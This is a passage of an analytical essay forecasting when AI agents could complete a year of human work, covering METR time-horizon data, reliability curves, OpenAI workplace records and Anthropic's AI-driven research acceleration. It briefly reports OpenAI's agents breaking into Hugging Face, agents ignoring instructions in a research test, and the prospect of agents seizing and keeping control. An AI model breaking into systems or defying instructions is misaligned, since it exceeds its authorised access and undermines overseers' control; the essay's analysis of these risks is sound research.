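Kwa agrees that the data are missing and says they are very hard to get. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

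Toby Ord offered a simple way to fill the gap. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts how Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If h is its 50% horizon and T is the length of the task,

P(success) = 2^(−T/h)

An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, a 25% chance at 80 hours and a 12.5% chance at 120. A year of work is 50 of these 40-hour periods, so the agent's chance of finishing it is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. On this model, present agents are far from being able to finish a year-long task in one go.

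The formula also gives the extra wait for higher reliability. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 99% success on year-long tasks about 22 months after they reached 50%. With METR's own curve, which has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the wait is about 28 months.

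Marcus is therefore right that the 50% date is too early for anyone who needs dependable work. But if the exponential trend continues at its recent pace and the curve keeps its shape, dependable work would come two or three years after that date. Nobody has yet checked the curve at success rates anywhere near 99%.

### Do failure rates fall as a task goes on?

Early in 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents having a constant failure rate. He now thinks the rate probably declines the further an agent gets into a task. An agent that has worked for a week without going wrong would then be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first hour.

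The results for Claude Opus 4.5 give some support for this. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes should have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its performance on long ones. This is weak evidence, because METR gets both horizons from one simple curve. Kwa warns that when a model improves at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can tilt and lower its 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at easier tasks.

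Fergus Hamilton, whose work Zhao also describes, fitted a more flexible formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life. When κ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. For an agent that has a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, the choice of curve makes an enormous difference at 2,000 hours:

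| Assumed curve | Chance of finishing a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | 1 in a million billion |
| κ = 0.9 | 1 in 15 billion |
| κ = 0.6 | 1 in 1,400 |
| κ = 0.37, Hamilton's value for people | 1 in 19 |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon of 8 hours | 1 in 30 |

All five curves agree exactly at 40 hours. They come apart only at lengths where METR has little or no data.

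Zhao argues that the shape of such a curve cannot show whether failure rates fall within a task, because the curve combines many different tasks. Imagine an agent whose failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 400 hours on the easy half of its tasks and 4 hours on the hard half. Its average success rate is about 47% on 40-hour tasks. On 400-hour tasks, it fails nearly all the hard ones but completes half of the easy ones, so the average is 25%. Someone who assumed a single half-life for all tasks would have predicted about 0.05% from the 40-hour result, and could wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

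Ord had noted the same possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves more generally that a curve like METR's could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually is. The curve could also come from failure rates that rise during a task, as they would if early mistakes caused later ones.

Running an agent several times on each task can help separate these explanations. If the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, differences between tasks account for much of the flat curve. If its results on the same task vary a lot, a falling failure rate becomes more plausible.

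Zhao cites an earlier finding that, in METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling failure rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, that result depended on the source of the human completion times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

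These results rest on assumptions that researchers cannot verify from the data. An agent's failure rate may also only appear to rise while it works, because a two-hour task may be more than twice as hard for it as a one-hour task. Zhao concludes that to tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Until someone does, both Ord's later view and its opposite are hypotheses.

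The dispute hardly changes the projected date for 50% success, which depends on the trend in time horizons. It matters a good deal for reliability, and for judging whether an agent deserves more trust in the eighth month of a project than in the first.

### Fifty weeks, one at a time

All these curves describe an agent that gets one attempt at the whole task. Suppose instead that a year of work splits into 50 one-week parts, an agent succeeds at each part half the time, and a check at the end of each week catches every failure. The agent repeats a failed part until it passes. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole year of work takes about 100 attempts, and rarely more than 120. Without the checks, the chance of getting all 50 parts right is again one in a million billion.

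On these assumptions, agents with a 40-hour horizon could already do a year of work if given more computing time, without any further doubling of the horizon.

Real checks miss some failures. If a check wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, about one in 21 accepted parts is bad, and the chance that the whole year's work is sound drops to about 9%. If it wrongly passes 1%, the chance is about 61%.

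The example also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's data suggest otherwise, since models tend to keep failing at the same tasks. If the agent always failed at a third of the 50 parts, about 17 would never pass, however often it tried. People would have to do those parts themselves, which would take about 680 hours, or find another way to divide them.

A developer with good tests and a project that splits easily into separate tasks might therefore get a year of work from agents well before METR's chart reaches 2,000 hours, with people finishing the parts that agents can't. Retrying doesn't help on projects where nobody can tell until months later whether a week's work was good, so the agent would have to keep the work on track by itself.

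## Whether test results carry over to real work

A projection from METR's chart gives a date for agents succeeding at year-long versions of METR's tasks. Premise 2 is about ordinary work, and the main empirical objection to it is that ordinary work differs too much from those tasks for the chart to be a good guide. Lee explains in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, like those in most AI tests. A year-long project usually has none of these advantages. The first request may be vague, colleagues may disagree about what it means, and a customer may change the goal in the fifth month.

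METR acknowledges much of this. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. METR scored every task automatically, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it can depend on value judgments. Few tasks required an agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalized a single mistake.

The choice of tasks may also make progress look faster than it is. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa writes that METR, like most developers of such tests, mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. This leaves out work that nobody expects models to do soon. Kwa also mentions SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI built from paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and how often a model succeeded, and Kwa doesn't know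 why. If human time is a poor predictor of success on real jobs, a time horizon for those jobs means much less.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

The most detailed evidence about real tasks comes from OpenAI, which examined what happened when its researchers gave work to coding agents. Its first figures, published in September 2026, cover January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its computing systems or manage projects.

 

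In November OpenAI published a longer series. The company had updated its method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two series can't be directly combined. The new figures are for tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

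In the earlier data, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A year of work contains 250 eight-hour days, so an agent that needed help on half of them would need it at least 125 times, while an employee with a weekly review has about 50 reviews a year.

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate was 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models. People can usually test such code by running it, so a lack of clear feedback can't be the only reason real work is harder.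 Agents may also struggle with large, unusual systems that only the company's own staff understand.

These rates could overstate or understate ability. Tasks with a known outcome are probably easier to check than the rest, and researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to ruin. But some requests were probably ambiguous or impossible, and a task that needed one small correction doesn't count as done without help. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users giving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI warns that its own researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success doesn't measure ability alone.

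Researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. In one poll, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still save researchers a lot of work if they can spot the failures. TechRadar reports that this takes close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

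### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam's 16-minute horizon at 80% success comes from these records. His 9-minute figure for Google comes from a similar chart Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment is reasonable and could matter a lot. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%.

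Naam then compares his workplace estimates with what benchmarks imply. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. These indirect estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his workplace figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times his workplace figure. The 4 hours he reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview is 15 times his workplace figure for OpenAI.

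Part of the gap may also arise because METR uses the times of people new to the code, and Naam accepts that an expert in the same code might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume expert speed, a tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

His claim that the gap is widening matters more. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. A rough check is possible with the two rows of OpenAI's November figures. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve gives these horizons:

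| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. Its October value matches Naam's, though he adjusted for bad requests and this calculation doesn't. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and its 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. The gap therefore widened at both success rates, but far more at 80%.

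Naam's data are good evidence that agents are less dependable at work than on tests, but weaker evidence that the gap will keep growing. The data cover only seven months, and the gap may have widened partly because researchers gave agents harder work within each group.

Evidence from outside the AI companies also suggests that agents find ordinary tasks difficult. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. The test gives agents emails, calendars and receipts, along with outdated information and fraudulent messages. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents missed the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts.

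### Testing judgment

Besides asking models to design tests of AI systems, METR's November update had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's graders considered none of the designs from the design task useful. Newsroom America's longer summary sounds more favourable, quoting METR's grades of "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both accounts can be right if the bar is a minimum standard and a design has to be better than that to be useful. The grades reflect a year of improvement that the first account leaves out, but they don't show that a model can yet design a test worth using.

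Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard to establish. Expert graders are expensive and may disagree, and a grade of "borderline" can't be converted into hours. Nobody can therefore chart progress on these tasks and check whether it is as steep as in the first chart.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a more realistic test that Peter Kirgis and colleagues ran in July 2026. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and agents tried to answer them. The agents couldn't find the answers online. They had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. They did the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original researchers, who had already spent months on the same questions, firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

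Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' records to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings.

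The agents also exceeded the page limit, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and stopped before spending half of their model budget. Developers can probably correct these faults with ordinary training, because a program can check page counts and spending. It is harder to train an agent to recognise when a promising idea deserves a second attempt, which it would have to do repeatedly in a year-long project.

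Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that agents had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But OpenAI's researchers report similar weaknesses. Infobae says some complained that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) quotes one researcher who thought he still had better judgment than the agents, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

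### What the same money buys

Agents can also fall behind people on a task that is easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain.

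Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

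At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, while a year of work costs $300,000, so the best agent was good value only up to about a ninetieth of the cost of a year's work. The comparison is rough because the budgets also cover computing, and later models may do better, but it suggests why success on a day-long task may not extend to a year-long one. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and an agent has to keep finding new ideas after the easy improvements are gone.

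### Problems with the measurement itself

Some critics doubt that METR's chart is reliable even for software. Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could have raised its model's score by training on similar contests. This is a real weakness, but it isn't evidence that any developer did so.

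*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts the trend over several years but not conclusions about shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly better, yet their margins of error overlap heavily. This objection counts most against claims that growth has recently sped up. For the long-run trend, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis partly addresses Witkin's criticism, because errors in the human times changed the horizons much more than the doubling time, but it can't address the complaint that the tasks are unlike real work.

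Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI ability has no proper scale. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has such a unit for ability. A small rise in a test score might therefore reflect a huge gain in ability, or hardly any. Lewis says researchers can usually use test results to rank models, but not to tell how much better one model is than another or whether progress is speeding up.

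Lewis is right that a doubled time horizon doesn't mean doubled ability. But premise 2 only requires a forecast of when agents will complete tasks of a certain length, and hours are a good measure of length. His argument does weaken the case for expecting the line to stay straight, because going from a week to a year might require far more improvement than going from an hour to a week, even if both look like a similar distance on the chart. The same problem affects METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic has become about twice as fast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests.

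### If the gap stays the same, or grows

People who think agents will soon be able to do a year of human work can accept most of this evidence and reply that a constant gap only delays the date. If workplace horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, horizons need to double about five more times. That takes 18 months if they double every 3.6 months, and 35 months if they double every seven. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings.

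Starting from his workplace figures, the projection to 2,000 hours at 80% success looks like this:

| Starting point, late 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (OpenAI) | 12.9 | 46 months (late 2030) | 90 months (2034) |
| 9 minutes (Google) | 13.7 | 49 months (late 2030) | 96 months (2034) |

At the faster pace, both dates still fall within five years. At the slower pace, neither does.

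This reply fails if the gap keeps widening. Workplace horizons would then be doubling more slowly than benchmark horizons, so the forecast would have to take its doubling time from the workplace trend instead of METR's chart. OpenAI's figures give a rough doubling time of five months at 50% success, which leads to 2,000 hours in late 2030, and 19 months at 80% success, which puts it around 2046. Seven months of data can't support either date with much confidence, but they show that a widening gap could move the date by far more than a constant one.

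Another reply is that success rates inside OpenAI are rising too. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without help nearly tripled in seven months. Whether or not the gap is widening, this rise is evidence against the view that progress on tests has no effect on real work. But by itself it doesn't support a date within five years, because the rise would have to continue through tasks hundreds of times longer than those OpenAI measured.

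A researcher could drop the forecast date for AI doing most work and still expect serious harm soon, because some dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, have results that can be checked. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, even the critic Naam expects narrow superintelligence in highly verifiable fields, including formal mathematics and parts of programming. OpenAI's agents were working on checkable tasks when they broke into Hugging Face.

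A widening gap doesn't affect this reply, but the reply supports a narrower claim than premise 2. It gives reason to worry about cyberattacks, whether a person or an agent starts them, but less reason to fear that agents will take control and keep it. Agents would have to anticipate how governments, companies and the public would respond over many months to do that, with little clear feedback about whether their plan was working.

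## Whether AI doing AI research would shorten the wait

All the dates so far come from extending past trends at a fixed pace. The pace may quicken, because AI research is skilled computer work, much of it can be checked, and agents can already do some of it. If agents speed up this work, researchers could build better agents sooner, and systems that can do a year of human work might arrive earlier than the dates extrapolated from METR's chart.

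### When the loop sustains itself

The argument is that AI agents speed up the development of better agents. Agents take over some research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, so researchers get more done in a month and the next generation of agents arrives earlier. Those agents can do tasks the previous generation could not, which speeds up research again. Rodriguez adds that each round leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

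Working against this, improvements get harder to find, because researchers try the obvious ideas first. For the loop to sustain itself, each generation must speed up research by more than the work needed for the next one grows. If each generation makes research s times as fast, and each new generation takes d times as much work as the last, then

time for the next generation = time for this one × d ÷ s

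Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each later one needs 20% more work, and the developer never adds staff or computers. The table shows how many months each generation takes.

| Effect of each new generation on research speed | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% faster | 12 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| 50% faster | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

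At 50%, the help from agents outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress keeps speeding up. At 10% it doesn't, and the feedback loop fades, but the fifth generation still arrives after six years instead of nearly seven and a half. Both sides sometimes overlook that agents can shorten the wait even if the loop never sustains itself.

In practice, the speed-up from each generation probably won't stay constant as it does in the table. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it instantaneous, research goes at most twice as fast, and better coding agents add nothing more. For research to keep speeding up, agents would have to take over the rest of the job, including choosing which experiments to run. Even then, they would have to wait for those experiments to finish on whatever computers the company has.

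METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Progress that fast would require something like the pattern in the bottom row of the table to continue for several more generations.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders who wanted to know whether the loop had started relied mostly on what AI companies chose to publish. On 5 November, METR published the results of a much closer investigation, for which it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

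Zvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code each team produced and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR says most of the staff who worked on the project shared this conclusion, though some disagreement remained. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years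 before.

METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though it calls that number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when progress first quickened in late 2025. People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that agents working entirely on their own will soon contribute more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

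Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but thinks publishing how to speed up AI progress would increase the risks METR worries about. His reason is plausible, but the 80% figure still rests on the judgement of a few well-placed people, who say much of what they saw could be interpreted in more than one way.

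Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing and safety document released with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, while METR calculated 1.9 from the same kind of test scores. According to Infobae, METR attributes the gap with the Haiku card to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October. The same models probably explain much of the gap with the Opus card, which came out about six weeks before METR's report. The Opus figure is also a minimum, so it is consistent with METR's 1.9.

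### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the full report.

Cotra notes that models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. If each source used to supply half of the progress and the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, she uses a range of two to three times.

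Finding new methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Her best guess is that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days of thinking, reading and typing for every day that passes.

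In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model put their gain at about 12 times, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The new figure is similar to Cotra's, but METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them without much thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

More careful surveys give smaller estimates. In METR's May survey (2026), respondents said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, since finishing a report three times as fast doesn't make it worth three times as much. It also gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents said.

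Another estimate comes from the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code's quality and wordiness have not changed. Under a common formula from economics, if coding had a weight of one third in research output, eight times as much code would multiply output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa. His main assumption is also doubtful, because agents often write longer code than a person would.

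According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain from AI is real only if Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance and technical staff who worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood thought a gain this large was very unlikely for the models Anthropic had at the time, and wrote that believing in it would mean expecting powerful AI much sooner.

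Redwood's doubt and Cotra's tenfold estimate came only months apart. Researchers may have gained a great deal from the newest internal models in that time. If they didn't, either Cotra's model requires too large a gain, or something other than AI caused more of the acceleration than METR believes.

### Other explanations

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that an AI company that hires more people and buys more computers every year should make faster progress even if its agents contribute nothing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps to produce better models and more revenue. This is also a feedback loop, but it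 can continue only while customers keep spending.

METR has a partial answer to Imas and Garicano. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's point about training is strong, but it doesn't cover the computing power companies use for experiments and for running agents. METR also looked at staff numbers and research spending, so the evidence Anthropic removed may include a full answer, but nobody outside can tell.

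Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use. Its chart would then steepen without any help from AI, and would steepen more than the industry's. Bot Mutiny reports a result that fits this pattern: METR's estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic adapts its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the early scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened. A speed-up of 1.4 across the industry would still be important, but well short of two years of progress in one.

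Another problem is that Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and agents probably help researchers most with the same kind of work. Progress on the index could therefore double while models improve much more slowly at choosing research topics or judging whether an argument is sound. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up, and it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined tasks. If it doesn't extend far, the parts of research that agents still do badly would limit the loop.

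METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and agents are still taking over more research tasks. In some cases, the index has grown more slowly than the models' effects on the world. These points deserve some weight, but each concerns a trend that may not last, whereas the index's limits already affect the estimate.

None of this settles whether the loop can sustain itself. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introducing an economic model of that question. A September paper led by Cunningham found that the feedback was not yet strong enough. His finding is compatible with METR's report two months later. In the middle row of the table, agents make research faster at every stage but the loop still fades, as it would if a company doubled its pace once and then stayed there.

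Whether Anthropic's pace will rise again depends on obstacles that may not have appeared yet. METR saw none that would stop progress in the next 12 months, so it infers a significant risk of further acceleration, though it admits it may be missing something important. Unfortunately, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of these obstacles from the public version, and critics would most want to check that part.

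### Where companies draw the line

AI companies have written this concern into their safety policies as thresholds at which they must act. A threshold can be based on a job, such as when a company's models can replace its junior researchers, or on the pace of progress, such as when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force since July 2026, uses the pace. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the line when two conditions hold:

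- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The extra speed plausibly comes from AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By then Anthropic plans to have the stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring that Rodriguez described.

A threshold based on the pace of research covers a case that one based on jobs would miss, because an agent that cannot replace a junior researcher can still make senior researchers faster. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's November findings describe such a case, in which progress roughly doubles while people still direct the work.

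But pace is hard to measure, and Anthropic does most of the measuring itself. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

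In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

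In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes it already has. Her view is reasonable, but it depends on the comparison period. The policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025 and suspects that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. A faster comparison pace would put the company below the threshold. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, and the pace without that help might have been slower, which would put the company above the threshold. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic thinks it stands.

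An uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 also makes a sharp threshold at 2 hard to enforce. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed the threshold may get that proof months late, after its agents have helped build the next model. For a warning threshold, it seems better to act when crossing is plausible, as METR thought it was in July, because a company that turns out to be wrong will have done some security work early.

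### What feedback does to the date

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI research. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

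That date doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. A three-month project is about 500 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a 50% horizon would reach 500 hours around the end of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and around the end of 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Mid-2028 lies between the two. But these horizons describe checkable tasks, and many of the most important decisions in a months-long research project are judgment tasks. An agent could have a 500-hour horizon and still abandon the best idea on the first day, as agents did in the test that Kirgis and colleagues ran.

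The recent doubling time of 3.6 months already includes some of the speed-up from feedback, because researchers built the models it is based on with the help of agents. Halving it to 1.8 months because METR found that progress had doubled in speed would count that part twice. Feedback brings the projected date for a year of work forward only if the pace rises from here.

Suppose the pace doubles once more, 12 months from now, and then stays there. The projections from earlier sections change as follows:

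| Starting point, late 2026 | Doubling time at first | Wait at a fixed pace | Wait if the pace doubles after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success (METR) | 3.6 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 40 hours at 50% success (METR) | 7 months | 40 months | 26 months |
| 16 minutes at 80% success (OpenAI's workplace data) | 7 months | 90 months | 51 months |

Feedback would only slightly change the date for people who already expect a year-long horizon in 2028, because few doublings of the horizon remain and most would happen before the pace rose. Their case for premise 2 therefore doesn't depend on it. Feedback matters much more to someone who trusts the workplace figures and the older pace, because one further doubling of the pace would move their date from 2034 to early 2031, which is within five years.

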